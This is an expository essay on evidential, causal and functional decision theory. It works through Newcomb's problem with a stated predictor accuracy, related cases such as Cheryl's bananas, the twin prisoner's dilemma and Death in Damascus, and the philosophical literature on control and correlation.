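# Can an agent control a correlation it is told about? Newcomb's problem and related cases

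## Choice, correlation and control

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The usual rule is to multiply the value of each possible result of an act by its probability, add these up, and choose the act with the highest total. Philosophers have disagreed for half a century about which probabilities to use. The disagreement matters only when an agent learns that its choice is correlated with a state of the world that the choice does not cause. In the most famous example, Newcomb's problem, someone has already put a million dollars in a box, or left it empty, according to a forecast of what the agent will do. Evidential decision theory (EDT) allows such a correlation to count in favour of an act, while causal decision theory (CDT) does not. The two theories nearly always lead to the same choice in ordinary life, so philosophers debate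 them using invented cases, some of them very odd.

### Acts, states and outcomes

A student is wondering whether to study for an exam. Her *acts* are the things she can choose: to study or not. The *states* are the ways the world might be that matter to the result, here passing and failing. An act and a state together give an *outcome*, and a number says how much she values it. Schwarz, in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives her these values, with her confidence in each state in brackets:

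| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 (0.9) | −8 (0.1) |
| Does not study | 5 (0.2) | −2 (0.8) |

A *probability* here is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. The figures in the table are *conditional* probabilities. Pr(pass | study) is her confidence that she passes, supposing she studies, and it equals Pr(pass and study) divided by Pr(study). The *expected value* of studying is 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1. The expected value of not studying is lower, at 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study.

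The argument for not studying wrongly treats passing as settled, when it depends on what she does. Not studying is better in both columns, by 5 to 1 if she is going to pass and by −2 to −8 if she is going to fail, so decision theorists say that it *dominates* studying. If she used the same probability of passing in both rows, not studying would always have the higher expected value. At 0.5, for example, it would be 1.5 against −3.5.

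Everyone accepts that dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states are independent of the acts. But Schwarz points out that "independent" can mean at least two things here, and choosing between them amounts to choosing between EDT and CDT.

### The barometer and the storm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. When atmospheric pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and a storm soon follows. Seeing the mercury fall should make someone more confident that a storm is coming, but forcing it down by hand should not.

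A state depends *evidentially* on a choice if learning of the choice should change one's confidence in the state. It depends *causally* on a choice if changing the choice from outside would change the state or its chance. The storm depends evidentially but not causally on the reading. Pressure explains the correlation. For anyone who already knows the pressure, the reading gives no further evidence about the storm, so the pressure is said to *screen off* the reading from the storm.

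One cannot tell from probabilities alone which kind of dependence is present. If a storm is more likely given a falling barometer reading, then a falling reading is also more likely given a storm, and the same symmetry holds whenever one event raises the probability of another. One needs to know something about causes to know that lowering the reading would not produce a storm.

Statisticians would call the link between the reading and the storm a spurious correlation, meaning that neither causes the other. In decision theory it helps to use the phrase more narrowly, for a correlation between an act and a state that gives no reason to choose the act. The theories disagree about whether every correlation without causation is spurious in this narrower sense.

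### The two formulas

The disagreement comes down to a single term. Sort the facts that make up a state into those the act influences, C, and those it does not, K. For the student, what she remembers on the day belongs in C, and the difficulty of a paper that the school has already printed belongs in K. Write u for the value of an outcome. Then for any act A:

EDT: V(A) = sum over K of Pr(K | A) × [sum over C of Pr(C | K and A) × u(K, C, A)]

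CDT: U(A) = sum over K of Pr(K) × [sum over C of Pr(C | K and A) × u(K, C, A)]

The part in square brackets is the same in both. It is what the agent should expect from A if K, one way the facts outside its influence might be, is true. The theories differ in how much weight they give each K. EDT uses the probability of K given the act, while CDT uses the unconditional probability of K.

In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow gets from EDT's formula to CDT's in two steps. EDT values an act by summing over whole states, each weighted by its probability given the act. Gallow first splits that probability into Pr(K | A), which reflects what the act merely *indicates*, and Pr(C | K and A), which reflects what the act *promotes*. CDT then keeps the second factor and replaces the first with Pr(K). Gallow credits this version of CDT to Brian Skyrms. Other versions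 use conditionals ("if she were to do A, S would obtain") or complete hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold.

If the difficulty of the paper is independent of whether the student studies, Pr(K | A) equals Pr(K) and the formulas give the same number. But suppose that the students who study also tend to be more talented. Then part of the gap between 0.9 and 0.2 reflects talent, which an evening of study will not change. EDT would count that part in favour of studying, while CDT would leave it out. So the theories can differ even in an ordinary case, though here the difference may be too small to matter.

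### Interventions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a case in which it does matter. Cheryl sometimes suffers from a potassium deficiency, which she cannot detect. The deficiency tends to make her eat bananas, which she enjoys, and it tends to give her migraines. Bananas have no effect on migraines. A *causal graph* shows this with an arrow from each cause to its effect:

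banana ← potassium deficiency → migraine

She has the deficiency on 20 percent of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. A banana is worth 1 to her and a migraine is worth −20. Should she eat a banana on her way to work?

Given that Cheryl eats a banana, the probability of the deficiency rises from 0.2 to about 0.69, and the probability of a migraine is about 0.65. Given that she doesn't, the probability of a migraine is about 0.12. Under EDT, the expected value is therefore about −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining, so she should abstain.

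Under CDT, an agent instead supposes that her choice is an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes and leaving the rest of the system as it was. On the graph, an intervention deletes every arrow that points into the variable. In a randomised drug trial, for example, a coin flip decides who takes the drug, so the things that normally affect who takes it, such as education or health insurance, no longer do. If Cheryl treats her choice as an intervention, she deletes the arrow from the deficiency to the banana. The probability of a migraine is then 0.26 whether she eats or not, and the expected values are −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining. The difference of one unit is the pleasure of eating the banana.

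CDT allows Cheryl to learn from her own behaviour. The plain probability of the deficiency is an average over what she might do, so it changes as she makes up her mind. If she becomes certain that she will eat the banana, she should assign the deficiency a probability of 0.69. Both expected values then drop, to roughly −12.1 for eating and −13.1 for abstaining, so eating is still better by one. But CDT requires her to use the same probability for the deficiency when she evaluates eating as when she evaluates abstaining.

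The disagreement vanishes if Cheryl believes that her choice this morning is an intervention. She should then not believe that the graph describes her this morning. The arrow into "banana" is gone, eating is no longer evidence of anything, and EDT also permits the banana. The encyclopedia entry suggests that an early defence of EDT by Huw Price could be read this way. Whether the disagreement vanishes then depends on whether a deliberating agent must see herself as outside the pattern she has heard about. It's hard to see why Cheryl must, since she grabs whatever is at hand, and the record that produced the correlation includes past days on which she felt just as free.

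### Managing the news

Jeffrey, who gave EDT its classic form, saw no real difference between preferring an act and preferring the news that one has performed it, since in acting "you make the news". David Lewis turned this phrase against EDT in *Causal decision theory* (Lewis 1988, first published in 1981), where he charged that the theory "commends an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters the agent has no control over. Cheryl's skipping her banana is a fair example of what he had in mind. She gives up a pleasure in return for a cheerful belief about her potassium level, which her choice does not change.

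A defender of EDT can reply that the charge assumes what it needs to prove. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) reject EDT but state this reply well in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. On this reply, an agent working out an act's consequences should consider only the possibilities in which she performs it, and Pr(K | A) is the probability of K among those possibilities. Isaacs and Levinstein also doubt that Newcomb's problem can support Lewis, because some theories agree with EDT there for reasons unconnected with news.

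In their own, cleaner case, John's captors privately toss a fair coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes green for heads or red for tails, with 90 percent reliability. Whenever John sees red, he may pay a dollar to rig the light so that any later flash is also red. After the first round, his captors erase his memory of it. John now sees red, and he is certain that he always makes the same decision when he sees it.

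If John doesn't pay, his confidence in torture is 0.9. If he does, the two flashes are either red and red, which leaves it at 0.9, or green and then red, which lowers it to 0.5. He can't tell which round he is in, so his confidence ends up between 0.5 and 0.9. Since paying lowers his confidence in torture, he should pay under EDT, even though paying only makes the signal less informative. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the argument is weaker on one contested view about evidence and memory loss. On that view, John learns from seeing red only that he sees red at least once, and paying no longer makes torture seem less likely. For anyone who rejects that view, the case is a problem for EDT that doesn't depend on an uncannily accurate predictor.

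### What control might mean

Lewis's complaint is about matters outside the agent's control, so it depends on what "control" means. The word can mean at least three things.

*Causal control* is the ordinary kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the commonsense idea that if C causes E, you can change E by manipulating C in the right way. The student has causal control over her chance of passing, but Cheryl has none over her migraine.

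An agent has *evidential control* over a state if choosing one act over another would raise the probability the agent assigns to that state. Cheryl has this kind of control over her migraine, and John has it over his torture. Many people would not call it control.

*Control through a computation* is the ability to fix the output of a piece of reasoning on which the state depends, wherever that reasoning takes place. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, explain it with calculators. Two working calculators, each given 6288 + 1048, will both show 7336. Neither influences the other, but both displays depend on the same sum. They call this link *subjunctive dependence* and contrast it with coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would leave the one in Tokyo pink. They hold that an agent and an accurate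 model of its reasoning are linked in the same way as the two displays, and functional decision theory (FDT) is their rule for choosing on that basis. The potassium deficiency does not work through Cheryl's reasons for eating a banana, so she has no control of this kind over her migraine. John has no such control over the coin either.

In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) distinguishes control from change to explain how someone could control what has already happened, which may sound absurd. Nothing done on Friday can turn the milk that was in the fridge on Monday into juice. But in a deterministic world nobody can change the future in that sense either, since it was fixed all along, and people still decide what to do. Even in such a world, though, the future depends causally on the choice and the past does not, and a causal decision theorist can hold that this difference is what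 matters for action.

### The question

Suppose someone tells an agent that its choice is correlated with a certain state but does not cause it. By stipulation, the agent lacks causal control over that state. Which of the other kinds of control does it have, and is that enough to act on?

The answer depends partly on what the agent has been told. In Cheryl's case, the probability of a banana given the deficiency is 0.9, while the probability of the deficiency given a banana is only 0.69, and someone could report either by saying that the two usually go together. EDT needs the second, the probability of the state given the act. The agent must also believe that this figure holds for its current choice after it has deliberated, not just for agents in general. If it does, it has evidential control. Whether it also has control through a computation depends on how the correlation came about, which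 the agent cannot learn from a percentage alone.

An agent can also refuse the stipulation that the correlation holds without a causal link. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, proposes that beliefs about causes should, by definition, constrain the conditional probabilities that an agent uses in deciding. An agent with good reason to think that its present choice makes a past state more probable should then conclude that causation works strangely in this case, rather than accept that it can exploit a correlation with no causal link. Price expects the objection that this only changes what the word "causation" means. The proposal would still matter in practice, because an agent told both "these go together, whatever you decide" and "you have no influence" would have to ask whether both can be true of its choice.

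## Newcomb's problem with a stated accuracy

Newcomb's problem puts an agent in that position. The physicist William Newcomb devised it around 1960 but never published it, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. In the usual version, a player faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that she would take both. The player knows these rules and knows that her choice has no effect on what is in the box.

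Nozick found that people split almost evenly, with each side thinking the other silly. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) reports that Newcomb, whom Benford knew, would have taken only the opaque box.

Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy and said only that the player has "enormous confidence" in it. Later writers often supply one. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) presents the problem as a game show whose host announces that the predictor is right 99 percent of the time.

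### The two calculations

| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Take the 99 percent, for now, as the probability of a correct forecast given the choice. Pr(forecast one | takes one) and Pr(forecast both | takes both) are then both 0.99. If the player values outcomes by the dollar, EDT gives:

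One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

For CDT, let p be her unconditional probability that the million is in the box:

One box: 1,000,000p

Both boxes: 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever p is. A causal decision theorist who knows she will take both will expect the opaque box to be empty, so p will be low. She can agree that one-boxers usually leave richer than two-boxers, but she thinks they could have left with another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

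EDT favours one box even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than chance. If the predictor is right with probability a about either choice, the two options are equally good when 1,000,000a = 1,000a + 1,001,000(1 − a), which gives a = 0.5005. At any higher accuracy, an EDT agent takes one box. The accuracy need not be the same for both choices, as long as the probability of the million given one box exceeds its probability given both by more than 0.001. Jeffrey's undated draft chapter *Decision* makes this point and calls the high accuracy of the usual story a red herring.

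### What "99 percent accurate" can mean

Suppose that 10,000 people play and 9,900 of them take both boxes. A predictor that always forecasts "both" is 99 percent accurate overall, but it is wrong about every one-boxer, and the opaque box is always empty. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box is then worth nothing and taking both is worth $1,000, so EDT and CDT agree.

Even a perfect record can come about like this. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, imagine a predictor that doesn't have the million, so it never fills the box. Someone explains this to each player, everyone takes the $1,000, and the predictor is never wrong. Nozick, a two-boxer, had thought the case for taking one box compelling if the player knew that the predictor never erred. In this example the player knows that the predictor never errs, but she should obviously take both boxes.

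The figure can be misread in another way. Schmidtz and Wright credit Levi (1975), in *Newcomb's many problems*, with noticing that "the predictor is right 90 percent of the time" most naturally describes how often a forecast comes true, Pr(takes one | forecast one). As in Cheryl's case, EDT needs the converse, Pr(forecast one | takes one), and the gap can be much wider than it was for her. Suppose a million people play. The predictor forecasts one box for 1,000 of them and both boxes for the other 999,000, and 99 percent of each kind of forecast comes true. Then 990 people take one box as forecast, and another 9,990 take one box although the predictor expected them to take both. Only 990 of the 10,980 one-boxers, about 9 percent, find the million. EDT therefore values taking one box at about $90,000, not $990,000. That still beats the $1,010 or so from taking both, because the million is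 so much larger than the thousand. If the predictor forecast one box for fewer than about one player in 100,000, EDT would favour taking both.

A predictor can also be accurate just because the player is easy to guess. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) describes a predictor that works out the probability that the player will take one box, then tosses a coin with that chance of heads to decide whether to put the million in. Suppose the player thinks there is a 1 percent chance that she will take one box, and the predictor knows nothing more about her than she does. The prediction and her choice will then match with probability 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent. But the chance of a million is 1 percent whichever she chooses, so she should take both boxes under either theory.

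If the predictor does know more than she does, its probability will tend to be higher when she is in fact going to take one box. Let q be her own probability that she will take one box, and let v be the variance of the predictor's probability, as she sees it. Then:

Pr(million | one box) − Pr(million | both) = v / (q(1 − q))

This value is 0 if the predictor knows nothing extra and 1 if it knows her choice for certain. EDT recommends one box when the value is above 0.001. The recommendation therefore depends on how much the predictor knows about her that she doesn't, and the predictor's overall score is a poor guide to that.

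Even a good estimate of Pr(forecast | choice) may not apply to an agent who differs from the people it was based on. Knab (2018), in *Three Problems in Formal Epistemology*, describes a cash machine in the desert with $1,000 sticking out of it. A thousand friends walk up one by one. Those who leave the money alone then discover that their bank credited them with a million dollars just before they declined. The machine detected some feature that made these people leave the money without knowing about the correlation. A newcomer who leaves it only because she has watched the others presumably lacks that feature. Her refusal is then no evidence that she has received a million, and Knab concludes that even under EDT she should take the $1,000. If she would have left the money even without watching the others, that fact already gives her all the evidence she can get, so actually leaving it adds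 none.

I find little to object to in this as an account of the machine.

But in Nozick's problem, as in the game show, the earlier players knew the rules. A 99 percent record with such players already includes people who took one box because they expected a good predictor to foresee that choice.

### A coin that decides whether the predictor errs

We can remove these ambiguities by specifying how the errors arise. Suppose the predictor's private forecast is always right. Before the player arrives, the predictor tosses a biased coin and keeps the result hidden from her. If the coin lands heads, which has probability 0.99, the predictor fills the box according to its forecast. If it lands tails, the predictor does the opposite. The toss is independent of the player's inclinations and choice, so the box matches her choice with probability 0.99 whatever she was inclined to do and whatever she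 chooses.

| | Heads (0.99) | Tails (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither option dominates in this table. Schmidtz and Wright draw the same contrast without the coin, noting that taking both boxes dominates if the columns are the two possible forecasts, but not if they are "predictor correct" and "predictor mistaken". The expected values in the coin table are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, but here the probabilities are unconditional, since the coin doesn't depend on the choice in any sense.

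This suggests an objection to two-boxers, who say that the contents would have been the same whatever they chose. If so, a different choice would have made a correct predictor wrong, but an agent does not control the predictor's accuracy. Perhaps we should instead hold the accuracy fixed and let the contents vary.

Suppose a player took one box, the coin had landed heads, and the million was there. Now suppose she had taken both boxes instead. If the coin had still landed heads, the box would have been empty and she would have had $1,000. If the million had still been there, the coin must have landed tails, and she would have had $1,001,000. She cannot hold both facts fixed, because under the rules of the story the coin and the contents together determine her choice. Yet the toss and the filling of the box both happened before she chose, and she had no causal influence on either. She therefore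 cannot keep the rules and also fully follow the advice to "hold fixed whatever you do not influence."

A causal decision theorist gives up the rules by treating her choice as an intervention. The coin then stays heads, the million stays where it is, and the private forecast is wrong, even though it was always right before.

She does then claim some influence over whether the predictor is correct, but only the ordinary kind. A forecast is correct if it matches what happens, so anyone who affects what happens also affects whether it is correct. If a friend bets that you will order the fish, you can make the friend wrong by ordering soup, but you have no influence over how well the friend knows you. The objection confuses whether a prediction is correct with how well the predictor knows the agent. "Correct" and "mistaken" are also unsuitable as columns in a CDT decision table because they depend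 causally on the choice.

The coin does reveal a real drawback of CDT, though. To evaluate the option she won't take, the causal decision theorist has to consider a situation that she is certain never happens, in which the coin lands heads and the box fails to match her choice. An EDT agent never has to consider it. The drawback disappears if the private forecast is itself slightly fallible, so it may come more from assuming a perfect forecast than from CDT.

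Wolpert and Benford give a proof of this clash. They describe two games, played by characters called Fearful and Realist. In Fearful's game, the predictor sets Pr(forecast | choice) and Fearful sets only Pr(choice), so she should take one box if the predictor is accurate. In Realist's game, the predictor sets Pr(forecast), which Realist cannot affect. She sets the probability of her choice, which must be the same whatever the forecast was, so she should take both boxes.

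Nobody can play both games at once, unless they are certain to choose one particular option. If Realist's choice is independent of the forecast, the predictor's success rate is Pr(forecast one) with one-boxers and Pr(forecast both) with two-boxers. These add up to 1, so they cannot both be 0.99. Wolpert and Benford remark that a player with Realist's freedom could change the predictor's accuracy. They conclude that Newcomb's problem has no answer until someone specifies which game it is.

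The proof works against anyone who says that her choice is statistically independent of an accurate forecast, but a causal decision theorist needn't say that. Cheryl could accept that her bananas went with her migraines and still use one probability for the deficiency in both rows. Wolpert and Benford also see it as a merit that their analysis stays the same if the "prediction" comes after the choice, when the predictor could simply look. Under CDT that change reverses the answer, because the choice would then cause the contents, and the player should take one box. Their mathematics leaves out whether the choice causes the contents, which is what the causal decision theorist cares about.

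### What would have happened

Causal decision theorists have a more general reply to any impressive record. The record lists what people chose and what they got, but not what they would have got by choosing otherwise, which is what a player needs to know. Lewis thought that if he took only one box, he "would be poorer by a thousand dollars" than if he took both. The same could be true of every player in the record, even if the predictor had never made a mistake.

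*Two-boxing is irrational* points out an odd consequence of holding the past fixed whichever choice we suppose the player makes. Consider "if I were to take one box, the predictor would have forecast that" and "if I were to take both, the predictor would have forecast that". With the past fixed, the conditional about the option the player won't take is false, even when the predictor is always right. The paper questions whether English conditionals work this way. People often reason from a supposed choice back to what must have come before it, which philosophers call *backtracking*.

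Viger and colleagues defend backtracking here. They agree that a run of lucky guesses gives no reason to take one box. But they argue that if the predictor succeeds because of a lawlike process, the player's psychology is a common cause of her choice and the contents, and if she had chosen differently, the contents would have been different. They compare the choice to a golfer's follow-through, which can't affect a ball already in the air. A golfer who plans to skip the follow-through will still hit bad shots, because the swing is a single movement.

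The comparison with a swing and its follow-through is good advice for someone who has not yet swung. It is less help to a player whose box is already full or empty, unless her choice is as hard to separate from her earlier psychology as the follow-through is from the swing. In that case, it is unclear how much of a choice she has left. It is also not enough for the process to be lawlike, since the link between the barometer and the storm is lawlike too.

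Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, traced the dispute to a choice about which facts to keep fixed. On one reading of "if I had taken both", the contents stay as they are and the predictor turns out wrong. On the backtracking reading, which Horgan argued is the appropriate one for this decision, the predictor stays right and the contents differ. The error coin shows why it is hard to settle this by appeal to the conditionals themselves, because each reading keeps one past fact fixed by changing another, and choosing a reading more or less decides the answer. John Martin Fischer tried to separate the two questions, claiming that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking conditionals and still rely on dominance, but Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argues that this fails.

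Causal decision theorists keep the contents of the boxes fixed when they compare choices, and this is not a special exception for predictors. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, points out that the same difficulty affects every choice in a deterministic world. On standard theories, if you had chosen differently, either something would have broken the laws of nature or the universe would have started out differently. Neither seems right if you keep fixed whatever is causally independent of the choice, and Gallow offers an account of conditionals that avoids both.

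Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that the choice had no causal bearing on the contents, but they question how a player could be sure of that. If the box is on a distant stage, someone is making noise underneath, and the predictor also works as a magician, a player with a million dollars at stake has reason to doubt Nozick's assurance. If the choice does influence the contents, with 99 percent reliability, the expected value of taking one box is $979,000 higher than that of taking both. If it doesn't, taking one box is worse by $1,000. A causal decision theorist should therefore take one box if she gives influence a probability above 1 in 980. Some people who feel drawn to one box may be responding to a doubt this small, in which case their intuition is no evidence for EDT.

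### Probabilities that stay put

Newcomb's problem threatened Jeffrey's own theory, and he eventually doubted that it was a decision problem at all. Fitelson (2005) noted in a review, *Subjective Probability*, that Jeffrey's last book ends with a new treatment in which he renounces much of what he had said before. The draft chapter gives an argument for his doubt.

While someone deliberates, her probability of choosing each option changes, ending up near 0 or 1. In an ordinary decision, the probabilities of the states given the acts stay the same during this process. The student's chance of passing if she studies doesn't go up as she becomes more inclined to study. Jeffrey proposes that this stability shows that she regards studying as promoting a pass, not merely as a sign of one.

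Newcomb's problem can easily specify too much for this. Suppose that 99 percent describes both Pr(forecast | choice) and Pr(choice | forecast), for either choice. These figures already fix the player's odds of taking both boxes:

Pr(both) / Pr(one) = [Pr(both | forecast both) × Pr(forecast both | one)] / [Pr(one | forecast both) × Pr(forecast both | both)] = (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.99) = 1

If Pr(choice | forecast) and Pr(forecast | choice) are both 0.99 for each choice, the agent must think herself equally likely to make either choice. If she comes to think one more likely, at least one of these probabilities has to change. According to Jeffrey, in a genuine decision problem Pr(choice | forecast) would change and Pr(forecast | choice) would stay at 0.99.

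He doubts that this would happen, and explains why using an urn that holds tickets marked "one" and "both" in an unknown proportion. The predictor draws a ticket to settle the forecast, and the player independently draws one to settle her choice. If she starts by thinking every proportion equally likely, the million has probability 2/3 given that she takes one box and 1/3 given that she takes both, so EDT favours one box. But as she becomes surer what she will do, she becomes surer of the proportion, and her own ticket gives her less evidence about the predictor's. Once she is about 99.9 percent sure of her choice, the difference between the two probabilities has shrunk to 0.001, and beyond that point EDT favours both boxes, whichever way she was leaning.

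In the error-coin version, by contrast, the box matches her choice with probability 0.99 whatever her inclination, so the case passes Jeffrey's test and EDT recommends taking one box right up to the moment of choice. By the same test, a player who believes the coin story is treating her choice as promoting the million, although she has also been told that it does not. This puts Jeffrey close to Price's view that such a player should question the stipulation. Jeffrey accepted that a perfect link between forecast and choice makes sense in the abstract but found it "very hard to swallow as a real possibility". He compared Newcomb problems to Escher's staircase, where each step looks fine but the whole staircase is impossible.

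Joyce (2006), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replies that Jeffrey overlooked how closely an agent's beliefs about her immediate acts are tied to the causes of those acts. By making up her mind, she creates evidence about what she will do that can outweigh any earlier correlation. She is therefore free to believe what she likes about her own choice, and Joyce concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and real counterexamples to EDT. This answers the worry that the figures fix her choice in advance, but it leaves open whether Pr(forecast | choice) is still 0.99 for someone who makes up her mind in this way. That depends on how the predictor works. If it made its forecast by copying her reasoning, the copy would have made up its mind in the same way.

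## A predictor that copies the agent's reasoning

The simplest case of copied reasoning has no predictor in it. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Yudkowsky and Soares make the agent's opponent a perfect psychological twin. The two know that they reason in the same way, and they choose in separate rooms. The agent wins:

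| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the forecast. Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure, and each theory treats them alike. Two CDT agents both defect and get $1,000 each, while two EDT agents who are certain they will choose alike both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

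### Two programs that cannot differ

Carlsmith thinks a case with exact copies is a stronger argument against CDT than Newcomb's problem. His agent is a deterministic computer program. Someone copies it, puts the copy far away and gives both programs identical inputs, including a whiteboard each. Whatever the agent writes on its board will also appear on the other one, even if no signal could travel between them in time. Someone could safely offer the agent ten million dollars to make the boards differ, because any trick the agent thinks of will also occur to the copy.

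If both computers work properly, the agent cannot cooperate while its copy defects. Carlsmith objects that CDT relies on this impossible outcome. Under CDT, an agent that is 99 percent sure its copy will defect values cooperation at $10,000, although any agent that cooperates in this set-up receives $1 million.

A causal decision theorist can reply that the $10,000 is what cooperating would bring if the copy's choice stayed as it is, not what a cooperator will receive. Cheryl likewise kept her potassium level fixed when she compared her options. But she could easily imagine having the deficiency and leaving the banana, since that happens on some days, whereas the program has to imagine giving a different output from an identical program with identical inputs.

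The match between the copies is fragile, since one of them could break it by throwing a real die. Carlsmith allows for small differences, such as a red hat for one copy and a blue hat for the other, and expects their choices to remain strongly correlated. A light that tells the agent its copy has already chosen is more likely to weaken the correlation, because some reasoners would defect on seeing it.

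The copy can also be made before the agent chooses. Suppose someone stored a copy of the agent's program on Monday, out of everyone's reach, and the agent chooses on Friday. If someone later runs the copy on Friday's inputs, it will choose as the agent did. Carlsmith concludes that on Friday the agent controls what the Monday copy was always going to do, although the agent neither causes nor changes anything about Monday.

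Functional decision theorists can describe this less dramatically by saying that the shared procedure controls both choices and the person merely carries it out. Suppose you make a decision after checking on a calculator whether 7 divides 1331, and someone else placed a bet yesterday after the same check. Both decisions depend on the same arithmetic, but it would be odd to say that you controlled the bet. On this description, control extends forward in time from each point where something runs the procedure, and never reaches back before the first run. It is also limited to what the procedure determines. Doing the same sum may lead two people to choose alike in a simple game, but it would not lead them to draw the same picture.

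If the predictor contains a good enough copy of the agent, she may not know whether she is the copy. Some people have hoped that this uncertainty would let a CDT agent take one box. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the copy or the real player, and cares only about how much money the real player gets. If she is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in. If she is the real player, taking one box costs her $1,000. Under CDT, taking one box is then better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

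Carlsmith answers that this depends on what the simulation wants. If the agent cares only about herself, whether she is the real person or the simulation, she should take both boxes, because the simulation gains nothing from filling the box. Uncertainty about which twin she is also gives a selfish agent no reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, since she gains $1,000 by defecting either way.

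### Setting the output of the procedure

Under FDT, the agent cooperates without any uncertainty about who she is. The twins compute the same function, so both their choices *subjunctively depend* on it, just as the displays of the two calculators depend on the same sum. The systems need not share a history, so the displays would still depend on that sum if humans built one calculator and aliens independently built the other on the far side of the universe. Causal dependence is a special case. A scribe who copies down what a calculator shows would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. If one of the systems is unreliable, the dependence is weaker but does not disappear.

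CDT and FDT differ in where the agent intervenes. Write do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to x. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give formulas that come to this:

CDT: U(a) = sum over s of Pr(s | do(act = a)) × u(s, a)

FDT: U(a) = sum over s of Pr(s | do(procedure = a)) × u(s, a)

Here s is a state and u is the value of the outcome. "Procedure" stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure, given what she believes, wants and has observed. Their slogan is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." In Newcomb's problem, the two kinds of agent use these graphs:

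CDT: act ← disposition → forecast → contents of the box

FDT: act ← procedure → forecast → contents of the box

A CDT agent evaluates her options by intervening on the act, which deletes the arrow from her disposition to the act and leaves the forecast unchanged. An FDT agent intervenes on the procedure that produces the act. Because the predictor copies that procedure, the forecast changes along with the act. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time about either output, Pr(million | do(procedure = one box)) is 0.99 and Pr(million | do(procedure = both)) is 0.01. An EDT agent uses the same probabilities, so both agents take one box.

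FDT does not count every correlation, however. Cheryl's reasoning does not affect her potassium level, so under FDT she should eat the banana. Similarly, suppose a predictor sends an FDT agent a truthful letter that makes paying him evidence that her house has no termites. She refuses to pay, because her reasoning does not affect whether the house has termites.

Levinstein and Soares accept that Newcomb's problem divides people too much to settle anything, and offer a case where they expect more agreement. Death predicts, without ever being wrong, where the agent will be tomorrow, and goes there. In Damascus or Aleppo, she gets 0 if she meets him and 1,000 if she escapes. On Mount Olympus, she gets 500 if she meets him, because she can then talk to the gods, and −1 if she doesn't. Wherever Death is, either city is better than Olympus, so a CDT agent never climbs the mountain and ends up with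 0. FDT and EDT agents climb it and get 500. The case makes CDT look bad, but a two-boxer has already accepted that an agent may do best by choosing a dominated option when someone predicts her, so it is not clear why this case should change the two-boxer's mind.

### Eye colour and nationality

Levinstein and Soares also explain when an agent following FDT would take both boxes. Suppose that 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both, that the agent has blue eyes, and that she knows the predictor bases its forecast only on eye colour. Her eye colour does not depend on the output of her decision procedure, so the forecast doesn't either. Under FDT she should therefore take both boxes, even if the correlation were stronger.

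The 99 percent here is Pr(takes both | blue eyes), which is not the probability used in EDT. A player who knows her eye colour already knows the forecast, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. She should therefore take both boxes under EDT too.

The theories give different advice only if the player doesn't know her own eye colour. Suppose that half of all players have blue eyes, that 99 percent of these take both boxes, and that 99 percent of the others take one. Taking one box then makes it 99 percent likely that her eyes are not blue and that the million is there, so EDT favours one box, while FDT still favours both. But EDT favours one box only if she thinks the pattern holds for people who decide as she does. If she is sure that she follows FDT, which gives the same advice to everyone in her position, she should doubt that the pattern holds for them.

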